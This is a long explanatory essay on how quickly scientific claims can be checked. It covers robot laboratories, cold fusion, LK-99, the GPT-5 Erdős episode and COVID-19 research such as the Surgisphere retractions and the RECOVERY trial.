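Two questions are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. A second run on one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Newer models may do better, but grading will still be slow. It took experts days, which is why Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers.

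### What robot laboratories speed up

Robots could relieve the shortage of laboratory work by running each test faster or running many more tests. The A-Lab ran continuously for 17 days and tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day. Rainbow, a four-module robotic system, made 3,648 batches of light-emitting crystals while searching for bright, pure colours, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). This search suits automation because instruments can measure brightness and colour directly, and the crystals do not have to be new.

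Automation speeds up weighing, mixing, moving samples, measuring and choosing the next experiment, but it cannot speed up a slow reaction. The A-Lab held its samples at temperature for only four hours, and slow reactions accounted for 11 of its 17 clear failures. When people reground some of these samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed. Heating samples for a week, as Di Gianluca and colleagues did in their Florida tests, would occupy a furnace 42 times as long as the A-Lab's four hours.

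More furnaces would let a laboratory heat more samples at once, which helps when the tests are independent but not when each experiment depends on the one before. If cells need two weeks to respond to a treatment and a project needs ten successive rounds, the project takes 20 weeks no matter how many robots the laboratory has.

Automated facilities are also expensive. DeepMind's essay cites $100 million from the US National Science Foundation for a national network of them, and the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory in the UK. If an £81 million facility ran only the A-Lab's 21 experiments a day for ten years, the building and equipment alone would add more than £1,000 to the cost of each experiment. Sharing the facility among many users would lower that cost, which is why DeepMind wants governments to build central facilities.

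There are still far more predictions than laboratories can test. Each of the large databases lists about 100,000 compounds as stable. At the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 80 years to try the compounds in a single database. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) says that automated synthesis has so far not changed the overall rate of discovery much.

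### Whether simulation can replace the tests

Some people expect better simulation to remove much of this work. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks.

Agrawal and his co-authors note that if each candidate a model suggests succeeds with probability γ, finding one that works takes 1/γ tests on average. The Florida tests had 3 successes in 34 attempts, or about 11 tests for each new compound. Di Gianluca and colleagues also describe an earlier study, limited to one well-understood chemical family, in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed as expected, or just over one test each. Better models can therefore remove most of the failed tests, which is a large saving when each test costs thousands of dollars, but they do not shorten the successful one.

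Scientists can also skip that last test if a simulation has a long record of being right. Many already use AlphaFold's high-confidence structures this way. But the record has to come from similar cases. One of the A-Lab's targets looked stable only because the standard calculation wrongly predicts that LaMnO₃, a compound chemists often make, is highly unstable. Across all its targets, the team saw no clear relation between calculated stability and successful synthesis.

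Drug trials are the hardest case because a track record of predictions takes so long to build. Researchers would have to test a program said to predict how patients will respond to a new drug on trials that had not yet reported results, and each trial takes years.

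## Fast public scrutiny of surprising claims, from cold fusion to LK-99

Researchers never repeat most findings, but dozens of laboratories can start testing a startling claim within days. Specialists repeat the experiment, look for side effects that should appear if the claim is true, and redo the calculations. They share their results in preprints, conference talks and online comments without waiting for a journal. In the cases below, researchers took between a weekend and a year and a half to reach a settled view.

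### Cold fusion: heat without neutrons

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, in a jar at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. One of the electrodes was palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of hydrogen. They said the jar gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. The equipment was so simple that scientists around the world tried to repeat the experiment within hours, according to the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the report of a panel requested by the US energy secretary.

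Physicists first looked for the by-products of fusion. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time, so one watt of heat from fusion would come with roughly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to give anyone standing a metre away a lethal dose within an hour. The neutron rate that Pons and Fleischmann reported was about a billion times too low for the heat they claimed. Known theory did not support their claim either. Deuterium nuclei in palladium sit about 0.17 nanometres apart, more than twice as far as in ordinary deuterium gas, which does not fuse at any measurable rate.

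Other scientists looked for errors in the heat measurement. The current splits some of the heavy water into gases, which carry energy away as they bubble out, so experimenters subtracted 1.527 volts times the current from the input power. A cell running at 10 volts and 1 ampere takes in 10 watts, so it should give off about 8.5 watts of heat. If a fifth of the gas recombines into water inside the cell, it releases about 0.3 watts, which looks like excess heat. Only two of the nine cells in the Utah paper showed more excess heat than complete recombination could supply, and only slightly more. Researchers who used closed cells, which recombine all the gas on purpose, very rarely found any excess. The panel also found that a calibration error of a few per cent would have invalidated nearly all the positive reports.

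When physicists met in Baltimore on 1 May, eight of the nine leading speakers at a cold fusion session considered the Utah claim dead. In July the panel described the evidence for a new nuclear process as "not persuasive" in its draft report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research*, and it reached the same conclusion in its final report in November. Among published results, the panel counted five groups that had found excess heat and 13 that had not.

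A small community still works on cold fusion. The panel explained that even the strongest supporters said the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any failed replication as a cell that had not worked. Utah opened a cold fusion research institute in August 1989 and closed it in 1991. Thirty years after the announcement, a team funded by Google reported in *Nature* that it had tried to reproduce the effect and failed.

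### Arsenic life and a retraction 15 years later

On 2 December 2010, *Science* published online a paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues claiming that a bacterium called GFAJ-1 could use arsenic in place of phosphorus, which all known life needs for its DNA. NASA, where some of the authors worked, had advertised a press conference about a finding relevant to extraterrestrial life, and the paper immediately drew criticism.

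Critics suspected contamination because the arsenic compound contained traces of phosphate, which the bacteria might have been living on, and the researchers had not purified the DNA enough to show that the arsenic was part of it. *Science* published eight critical comments with the researchers' response, and in 2012 it published two failed replications. A team at ETH Zurich found that the bacterium, GFAJ-1, tolerates arsenic extremely well and is very good at scavenging phosphorus, according to Science News' *Arsenic-based life gets even more toxic*. The other team found no detectable arsenic in the DNA, according to the title of its paper, which is listed in the references of The Scientist's *Retraction of Controversial Arsenic-Life Paper Stirs Debate Among Scientists*. About 19 months after publication, most specialists considered the question closed.

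*Science* did not retract the paper until 24 July 2025, according to Science Chronicle's *At long last, Science retracts controversial, hyped up paper on ‘arsenic life’* (2025). Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, explained that in 2012 the journal retracted papers only if data had been manipulated or the authors themselves came forward. It now also retracts papers whose experiments do not support the main conclusions, even if nobody acted dishonestly.

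Most of the authors objected to the retraction. According to Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025), they stand by their data and consider disputes about conclusions a normal part of science. One of them, Ariel Anbar, said the group had answered the contamination argument in 2011 and that the failed replications had not faithfully copied their conditions. He also complained that the editors gave contamination as a reason in a blog post they had not shown to the authors, but not in the retraction notice.

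Anbar's complaint about the process seems fair, since a retraction notice should say what was wrong. His scientific defence is weaker. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when the paper appeared, asked why the authors had not done the obvious experiments in all the years since. Steven Benner, a chemist who had doubted the claim from the start, objected to the retraction for a different reason. He argues in Vergano's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy* that the paper should stay as an object lesson in how science corrects wrong results. Readers can learn that from the paper if they also find the comments and replications. Specialists had made up their minds by 2012, so the retraction mainly helps readers who find only the paper.

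Fast public criticism also took a toll on Wolfe-Simon, who withdrew from science after becoming the target of intense attacks online.

### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

On 23 September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment, in an underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy, reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, and these had come 730 km through the Earth from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. The team timed more than 15,000 of them. The journey took 2.4 thousandths of a second, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. CERN called for independent measurements in its announcement, which is reproduced in SpaceRef's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*.

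The first strong objection came a week later. Cohen and Glashow (2011), in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities*, calculated that neutrinos travelling at the claimed speed would lose energy by giving off pairs of electrons and positrons. Few high-energy neutrinos would then have reached Italy, yet OPERA's detector had recorded them. But the calculation depended on a theory that other physicists could change. By November, Evslin (2011), in *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models*, was reviewing several new models, including some that avoided this objection by having particles outrun light only inside dense matter such as rock.

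The OPERA team also repeated its own measurement. CERN sent pulses only three nanoseconds long, so the team knew much more precisely when each neutrino had set out. *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) describes this test, in which about 20 recorded neutrinos still seemed to arrive early. The test removed one possible source of error but relied on the same timing equipment, so any fault there would have affected both measurements.

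Physics Today's *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result* (2012) reports that on 23 February 2012 CERN announced two possible problems the OPERA team had found in its timing equipment. A problem in an oscillator used with the GPS clocks would have made the neutrinos look slower than they were, while one in the fibre-optic timing system would have made them look faster. On 8 June CERN reported that OPERA and three other experiments at Gran Sasso had all measured a speed consistent with that of light, and it attributed the original result to the fibre-optic fault, according to its *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2012). The team's corrected paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), gives an arrival time consistent with the speed of light, based on 15,223 neutrino events.

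Outsiders could say within a week that the result was probably wrong, but only people with access to the equipment could find out why.

### How copper sulphide imitated a superconductor

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance and pushes out magnetic fields. Every confirmed superconductor needs extreme cold or extreme pressure. On 22 July 2023, Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and their colleagues at a start-up in Seoul posted two preprints claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, superconducts at room temperature and normal pressure. They had seen its resistance fall sharply as it cooled, and a video showed a piece of it partly hovering over a magnet.

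Physicists had heard similar claims before and had a name for them, "unidentified superconducting objects", according to Jain, in *Solving the LK-99 puzzle*. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois who works on copper sulphide, noticed two clues in the preprints. The first was that the published recipe did not balance, meaning that the atoms going in did not match the atoms coming out. Jain suggested this balanced version:

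5 Pb₂SO₅ + 6 Cu₃P → Pb₉Cu(PO₄)₆O + 5 Cu₂S + Pb + 7 Cu

For each unit of LK-99, the reaction makes five units of copper sulphide, Cu₂S. The Korean team had detected copper sulphide in its X-ray measurements.

The second clue was the temperature at which the resistance dropped, which the team had reported as 104.8 °C. Jain knew that copper sulphide changes its structure at 104 °C. Above that temperature, its copper ions move around almost like a liquid inside a rigid framework of sulphur. Copper sulphide exposed to air loses some of its copper atoms, which creates "holes", missing electrons that allow a current to flow. Holes move much more easily through the ordered structure below 104 °C than through the disordered one above it. Air-exposed copper sulphide therefore suddenly loses much of its resistance as it cools past 104 °C.

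LK-99's resistivity fell about tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.002 ohm-centimetres. The lower value is still about a thousand times that of copper wire, while a superconductor has zero resistivity. The team's supporters could reply that small superconducting regions were scattered through a poor conductor, so it took experiments to rule this out.

Copper sulphide also explained other apparent signs of superconductivity. A strong enough current destroys superconductivity, and the sample's resistance had jumped back up when the team raised the current. Jain suggested that the current had simply heated the sample past 104 °C, which Liu and colleagues later confirmed in *Phases and magnetism at the microscale in compounds containing nominal Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O* (2023). The team had also seen a peak in the heat needed to warm the sample, because its structural change absorbs energy. Jain concedes that copper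 sulphide does not fully explain the team's measurements in magnetic fields.

Researchers tested the claim quickly. A group led by V. P. S. Awana reported the first attempt to replicate it at the end of July and found no superconductivity. On 7 August a team at Peking University reported that its own samples half-levitated because they were weakly magnetic, like iron filings. Derrick VanGennep, a former physicist working in finance, got the same effect from a pellet of graphite with iron filings glued to it.

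On 8 August a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described a direct test of the copper sulphide explanation. Garisto reported in *Nature* on 24 August that the team heated one sample in a vacuum, which left it with 5% copper sulphide, and another in air, which left 70%. As the samples cooled, the first one's resistance rose smoothly, while the second's plunged near 112 °C. The team's paper, *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), reports that the resistance never reached zero.

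On 14 August, 23 days after the first preprints, researchers at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart reported that they had grown pure crystals of LK-99 without sulphur. The crystals were purple and transparent, with a resistance of millions of ohms, so the pure material is an insulator.

Early calculations had been a poorer guide. Several found "flat bands", energy levels at which electrons move slowly, which sometimes accompany superconductivity, but they relied on a guess about how the atoms were arranged. When a US–European group worked out the arrangement with precise X-ray measurements, it found that the electrons were stuck in place and could not carry a supercurrent.

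Later work also traced LK-99's odd signals to copper sulphide. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) reproduced the signals by following the Korean recipe closely, then found them in pure copper sulphide but not in a sample of LK-99 without it. Some groups still study the material. *Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials* (2026) traces other unusual magnetic behaviour at low temperatures to a different copper sulphide, CuS.

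### Problems that were only listed as open

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left behind thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025), the post appeared over a weekend.

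eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom replied on X that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, which Bloom's site listed as "open" only because he didn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake and most of them deleted their posts. It adds that finding scattered old papers is useful in itself, and that Terence Tao sees this kind of work as AI's most immediate value to mathematics.

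The person who kept the list could correct this claim without checking a proof, because the only question was whether the results were new. A similar mistake followed at Christmas, when Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price announced an AI solution to Problem 333. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind looked through 700 problems that the site listed as open, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others.

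### Early confirmations that were wrong

Some of the first groups to repeat a surprising experiment confirm it by mistake. On 10 April 1989, the Georgia Institute of Technology announced that it had detected neutrons from cold fusion. It withdrew the claim three days later because its detectors had reacted to heat. On 11 April, a group at Texas A&M University reported getting 20% to 80% more energy out than it had put in, but withdrew the result in June, when members of the panel visited. In August 2023, a preprint that Liu and colleagues cite reported that LK-99 levitated at room temperature, while the Peking team was finding the magnetic explanation.

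Such mistakes are likely when many laboratories try at once. If 40 laboratories each have a 5% chance of a false positive, on average two of them will "confirm" a false claim, and the chance of at least one false confirmation is 87%. Positive results probably also come out sooner, because a laboratory that finds nothing has to check for mistakes first. Two or three early confirmations are therefore weak evidence unless they include something that a false positive would be unlikely to produce, such as neutrons in the right numbers.

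Counting laboratories is a poor way to settle a claim. If the cold fusion panel had included unpublished reports, its count would have been 16 groups with excess heat in at least some cells and 26 without. The missing neutrons expected from fusion counted against all 16, even though the totals would have suggested a live dispute.

### What made some corrections fast

| Claim | Announced | Largely settled | Time taken | What a decisive check required |
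|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold fusion | 23 March 1989 | 1 May 1989 | Under six weeks | Palladium, heavy water and a neutron detector |
| Arsenic life | 2 December 2010 | July 2012 | 19 months | The bacterium and very pure DNA |
| Fast neutrinos | 23 September 2011 | 8 June 2012 | Eight and a half months | A neutrino beam and a detector 730 km away |
| LK-99 | 22 July 2023 | 14 August 2023 | Just over three weeks | Common chemicals and a furnace |
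| GPT-5 and Erdős | October 2025 | The same weekend | A day or two | Knowledge of old papers |

The dates in the third column are approximate because many physicists never believed in the faster-than-light neutrinos and some researchers still believe in cold fusion.

Cold fusion and LK-99 could both be tested with cheap materials, so many laboratories took part, but that alone didn't settle either claim. LK-99 had the clearer test, because a superconductor has zero resistance, which a measurement either shows or doesn't. The heat reported in cold fusion experiments was a small difference between two large numbers, so people could argue about it for years.

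Claims were also easier to settle when someone could explain the misleading signal and produce it at will. The Chinese Academy of Sciences team could make the drop in resistance appear or disappear by changing the amount of copper sulphide, which left little support for the claim of superconductivity. The discovery of OPERA's fibre-optic fault similarly undermined its claim of faster-than-light neutrinos. Critics of cold fusion found several possible errors in the heat measurements but no single cause for all the positive reports, which may be one reason the idea survived.

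Open information helped, even when it was incomplete. The Korean team had published the exact temperature and the X-ray data, which let a chemist in Illinois suggest the answer without making a sample. But their recipe was too vague, and *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023) attributes the wide variation between laboratories to it. They also did not share their samples. Pons and Fleischmann did not publish a paper until 18 days after their press conference, so the first laboratories to repeat their work had few details.

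Wide interest may be the hardest condition of fast scrutiny to supply. The A-Lab published diffraction data with its claim to have made dozens of new materials, and outsiders re-examined the data, but the dispute still took about two years to settle. Far fewer people cared about it than about a superconductor that could transform power lines.

### How many such efforts a field can sustain

Each of these efforts took time and money from other work. The cold fusion panel estimated that Americans spent several tens of millions of dollars on experiments in about eight months. That is at least ten times the cost of the project that repeated 50 cancer experiments, even without adjusting for inflation. Theorists spent weeks building models to explain the OPERA result, which a fault in the timing system had produced.

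A rough calculation illustrates how few startling claims a field can check this way. Suppose 100 laboratories can test a new material, and half of them spend a month on each claim. Each claim then takes 50 of the field's 1,200 laboratory-months a year, so 24 claims would take up all of its time. If the laboratories spend a tenth of their time on such work, they can check about two claims a year. If five laboratories agreed to share the work on each claim, it would take a tenth of the effort, and the field could check 24. But fewer independent attempts would give less protection against error, and if two of the five made the same mistake, there would be few others to notice.

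Where machine checking applies, people can verify far more results. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis the day after he released it, because software kernels did most of the checking. In other fields, even enthusiasts run short of time, as they did when thousands of pandemic preprints appeared.

The Erdős site may already be close to its limit. Bloom says that people with little mathematical training now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. Tao has stepped away from the site's community to get his own work done. Noga Alon of Princeton, who solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI solves them. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, about distances between points, and nine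 leading mathematicians wrote comments on the proof for a companion paper. Giving the same attention to each of the 372 families of results that OpenAI released in October would take 3,348 comments.

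## COVID-19 as a test of fast science

Doctors in Wuhan identified the first cases of COVID-19 at the end of December 2019. By the end of October 2020, researchers had released more than 125,000 papers and preprints about it, according to *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* (Fraser, Brierley et al., 2021). The preprint server bioRxiv received 78 preprints on Zika and 10 on Ebola during those outbreaks, while bioRxiv and its medical sister site, medRxiv, received 10,232 on COVID-19 in ten months. Doctors and governments acted on some of these results within days, so mistaken results could do harm before anyone had checked them.

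### Faster journals and changing preprints

About a quarter of the 125,000 items were preprints. Journals also sped up. *Global academic response to COVID‐19* (Helliwell, Bolton and colleagues, 2020) found that early COVID-19 papers took a median of 5 days from submission to acceptance, compared with 71.5 days for papers on MERS, a related disease. *Monitoring Information Flow on Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* cites an analysis of 14 journals that found a smaller change, with average turnaround falling from 117 days to 60. The five-day median probably includes many short pieces, since *Publication Non Grata*, a study of five leading medical journals, found that most of their COVID-19 articles up to May 2020 were editorials, letters, news and similar items.

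A fast review can still be careful. Most of the usual delay is waiting, so a journal can save weeks without cutting the few hours referees spend reading. But an editor with five days has to use whichever referees are free, and they may not be the best qualified.

*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with the versions that journals had published by April 2020. A main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2% of the COVID-19 abstracts and 7.2% of the non-COVID-19 abstracts. Only one abstract contradicted its earlier version. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* examined 152 trial preprints from 2021, and journals had published 119 of them. Outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions differed in 65 of those 119, but the main conclusion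 changed in only two.

Both studies included only preprints that a journal had accepted, so they cannot show how reliable the rest were. Readers who relied on a COVID-19 preprint that later passed review would usually have reached the right conclusion, but they could not know in advance which preprints would pass.

Retractions of COVID-19 papers were no more common than in other medical research. Furuse (2024), in *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found 40 retracted COVID-19 papers from 2020 to 2022 in PubMed, an index of medical research. That was a lower rate than for papers on tuberculosis, hepatitis C or influenza in the same years. Furuse warns that PubMed omits some preprints and that more retractions will follow. *Characteristics of Retracted Research Articles About COVID-19 vs Other Topics* used a larger database and counted 138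 by May 2022, including 37 preprints. Authors or journals withdrew 82% of these within six months, compared with 60% of retracted papers on other subjects.

A low retraction rate is weak evidence that the papers were sound, because journals retract few papers in any field. The faster withdrawals were probably due in large part to the number of people reading the papers.

### Two papers on data nobody could inspect

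Surgisphere, a US company, said it held the health records of COVID-19 patients in hospitals around the world. On 1 May 2020 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a study based on its data, which found that some common blood-pressure drugs did not put COVID-19 patients at greater risk. On 22 May *The Lancet* published a second study, of 96,032 patients, which linked hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs that many doctors were trying against COVID-19, to about 30% more deaths.

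The next day, the World Health Organization (WHO) paused the hydroxychloroquine part of Solidarity, its multinational trial, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Organization pauses hydroxychloroquine arm of multinational COVID-19 treatments trial*. The UK's regulator asked every hydroxychloroquine trial in the country to pause recruitment, and France halted its trials.

Statisticians began criticizing the *Lancet* paper online within days, and on 28 May, 146 researchers published an open letter, *Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (Watson and colleagues, 2020). It listed ten problems, some of which anyone could have found by checking public figures. The *Lancet* paper reported more deaths in five Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded. It also implied that Surgisphere's hospitals accounted for nearly a quarter of Africa's cases and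 40% of its deaths, and had monitors that could detect irregular heartbeats lasting only seconds.

*The Lancet* first published a correction, according to which the findings had not changed. James Watson, the Oxford statistician who was the letter's contact, told The BMJ (*Covid-19*) that the correction dealt with only one of the ten points. The authors who did not work for Surgisphere then commissioned an independent audit. They report in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) that the company refused to hand over the full dataset, citing client agreements, and that the auditors withdrew. On 4 June both journals retracted their papers, one 34 days after publication and the other 13. In the retractions, the authors did not say that the data were false, only that they could not vouch for them.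 According to *Retraction* (Mehra, Desai and colleagues, 2020), not all of the first paper's authors had been given access to the raw data.

In *Data transparency* (Wise, 2020), Elizabeth Loder, head of research at the *BMJ*, said that referees and editors struggle to detect carefully orchestrated fabrication. That is a fair defence of referees in general, but it is weaker here because a comparison with Australia's official death count would have raised suspicion. Referees could also have asked whether every author had seen the data.

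The earlier paper may be the more worrying one. It had been out for three weeks when the second appeared, and it was retracted only because the two shared a data source. Its conclusion was reassuring and agreed with two other studies that the journal published on the same day, so few readers had a reason to look closely. The *Lancet* paper contradicted what many doctors and politicians hoped. It also threatened other trials, so the investigators running them had good reason to examine it. Peter Horby, who was running a large hydroxychloroquine trial at Oxford, signed the open letter.

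### Ivermectin

Surgisphere's data also helped popularise ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms. An April 2020 preprint reported that 0.7% of COVID-19 patients who took it had died, compared with 18.6% of those who did not, according to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*. Any doctor who used a drug that prevented 96% of deaths would have noticed the effect. The preprint nonetheless prompted wider use, and several Latin American governments authorised the drug, according to MyJoyOnline. The preprint later disappeared from the internet.

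A second preprint did more lasting damage. In November 2020 a team led by Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt posted a trial with several hundred patients on Research Square, reporting that ivermectin cut deaths by about 90%. Researchers included it in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials. Meta-analyses give more weight to larger trials and to those with more deaths, so a single flawed study can determine the result.

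In July 2021 Jack Lawrence, a student in London, obtained the trial's data file. He found repeated patient records and deaths dated before the trial began, and Research Square withdrew the preprint. Furuse writes that when one group later removed the retracted and questionable studies from its meta-analysis, the apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant. Some people who took ivermectin against COVID-19 suffered severe side effects. In March 2022 a trial of 1,358 patients in Brazil found no significant benefit.

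| Paper | Released | Time until withdrawal | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint claiming that the virus contained parts resembling HIV | 31 January 2020 | Three days or less | Public comments from specialists |
| Surgisphere on malaria drugs | 22 May 2020 | 13 days | Comparison with official figures |
| Surgisphere on blood-pressure drugs | 1 May 2020 | 34 days | Scrutiny of the other Surgisphere paper |
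| Elgazzar's ivermectin trial | November 2020 | Eight months | One student who read the data file |

The slowest correction was the one that required someone to examine the underlying data. Meta-analyses normally use published summaries, and an invented trial can have a plausible summary.

### RECOVERY and dexamethasone

Horby and Martin Landray, also of Oxford, enrolled the first patient in the RECOVERY trial on 19 March 2020, nine days after the first draft of the protocol. They had removed almost everything that makes trials slow. Staff at 176 British hospitals filled in a short web form, and a computer assigned each patient at random to usual care, alone or with one of several drugs. Staff completed one more form when the patient died, went home or reached 28 days. One usual-care group served as the comparison for several drugs at once. Nobody took a placebo, so doctors knew who was getting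 which drug. This could bias their judgement of symptoms but could hardly affect a count of deaths within 28 days.

The first clear answer concerned hydroxychloroquine, and it came partly because of Surgisphere. *Inaugural Lifestyle Medicine Editorial* explains that the regulator, alarmed by the *Lancet* paper, asked RECOVERY's independent monitoring board to examine the trial's results. Of 1,542 patients who took the drug, 25.7% had died, compared with 23.5% on usual care, a difference that chance could explain. The investigators stopped enrolling patients in the hydroxychloroquine arm on 5 June. WHO had restarted its own hydroxychloroquine arm two days earlier, according to the World Economic Forum's *WHO ‘especially worried’ over Central and South America; hydroxycholoroquine trial resumes* (2020). The false alarm had paused that arm for 11 days, and WHO stopped it for good on 17 June.

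On 16 June, 89 days after the first patient enrolled, the Oxford team announced that dexamethasone saved lives. This cheap steroid dampens the immune response that damages the lungs in severe cases. The table shows the deaths within 28 days that the team later reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

| Patients' condition when they entered the trial | Dexamethasone | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
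| On a ventilator | 95 of 324 (29.3%) | 283 of 683 (41.4%) |
| On oxygen only | 298 of 1,279 (23.3%) | 682 of 2,604 (26.2%) |
| Neither | 89 of 501 (17.8%) | 145 of 1,034 (14.0%) |
| All | 482 of 2,104 (22.9%) | 1,110 of 4,321 (25.7%) |

Treating about eight patients on ventilators therefore prevented one death. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit and may have been worse off. The treated group was about a year older on average, and after adjusting for age the team estimated that treatment reduced the overall death rate by 17%.

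The team posted the full results as a preprint on 22 June, six days after the announcement. The preprint gave slightly lower death rates than the announcement had, 21.6% and 24.6%, but the same 17% reduction. Until then doctors had only a press release, and some objected to changing treatment on that basis. The result held up, but a press release about Surgisphere's findings would have looked much the same.

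A trial a twentieth the size of RECOVERY would have given dexamethasone to about 16 patients on ventilators, too few to show which patients benefited. With 100 patients in each group, a trial of a drug that lowered deaths from 25.7% to 22.9% would have had about a 7% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit. Most COVID-19 trials were small. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration reported in 2021 that only about 5% of the 2,895 trial arms they examined were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer.

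Small trials also hindered large ones. According to *Inaugural Lifestyle Medicine Editorial*, one small hydroxychloroquine study, reviewed by a journal within 24 hours, led France and Italy to use the drug routinely, which made it harder to complete trials big enough to test it. A randomised trial of the drug with 62 patients, posted on 30 March, became the fifth most cited COVID-19 preprint in the period Fraser and colleagues studied. RECOVERY's hydroxychloroquine paper appeared three and a half months after that preprint.

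British hospitals had the advantage of a single national health service and medical leaders who urged them to join the same few trials. Countries with many separate hospital systems would have found this harder to copy. But RECOVERY shows that researchers can be both fast and reliable if they agree on the question before collecting data.

### The dispute over airborne spread

More evidence did not always bring agreement. On 28 March 2020, WHO posted on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". It believed the virus spread mainly on surfaces and in droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two, so it recommended keeping a distance and washing hands. If people could also catch the virus from fine particles floating across a room, ventilation and better masks would matter much more.

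Hospital rules distinguished droplets from floating particles at a diameter of 5 micrometres, or thousandths of a millimetre. Physics puts the boundary elsewhere. In still air, a small droplet of diameter *d* takes a time

*t* = 18*ηh* / (*ρgd*²)

to fall a height *h*, where *η* is the viscosity of air, *ρ* the density of the droplet and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. From a height of 1.5 metres, a 5-micrometre droplet takes about 33 minutes to land, a 50-micrometre one about 20 seconds, and only at around 100 micrometres does the time drop to five seconds. Linsey Marr, an aerosol scientist at Virginia Tech, and her colleagues later traced the 5-micrometre figure to research on tuberculosis, where it marked the particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs.

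Evidence of airborne spread accumulated quickly. A preprint of 10 March reported that the virus survived in laboratory aerosols for at least three hours. On the same day a choir rehearsed in Washington state, and 53 of the 61 people present fell ill. A preprint of 7 April examined 318 outbreaks in China, all of them indoors. In July, 239 scientists supported an appeal to health authorities to recognise airborne spread. A preprint of 4 August reported infectious virus in the air of a hospital room, metres from the patients.

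WHO had some grounds for doubt. The laboratory aerosols came from a machine, the choir had sat close together and shared snacks, and close contact could also explain the indoor outbreaks. COVID-19 also seemed far less contagious at first than measles, the standard example of an airborne disease. Until August nobody had reported growing the virus from room air in this way. But the evidence for spread by surfaces was no stronger, and WHO held it to a lower standard. On 9 July WHO conceded that airborne spread indoors could not be ruled out, and at the end of April 2021 it updated its public guidance to say that people could catch the virus from particles that linger in the air.

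That was 13 months after the post. Faster publishing could not have shortened the delay much, because the main findings had been public since spring 2020. Critics blamed the membership of WHO's advisory group, in which specialists in hospital infection outnumbered people who studied how particles move through air. The episode may also have reduced public trust. Easier checking does little in a case like this, where experts agree on most of the measurements but disagree about how much proof is needed before issuing a warning.

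### How a lasting rise would differ

During the pandemic, researchers dropped other work to write and check papers on COVID-19, and editors gave those papers priority. *Publication Non Grata* found that COVID-19 accounted for 60% of articles in *The Lancet* and 81% in the *BMJ* in May 2020, which left less room for specialists in other diseases. If output rose in every field at once, journals could not borrow referees from quieter fields. COVID-19 made up about 2.5% of the roughly five million papers and preprints released in 2020. Doubling output everywhere would add 40 times as many papers as the world produced on COVID-19 in ten months.

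New COVID-19 preprints on bioRxiv and medRxiv peaked at 1,967 in May 2020 and then fell month by month. A field can work through a temporary backlog, or ignore it once the emergency is over, but it can do neither if the backlog keeps growing.

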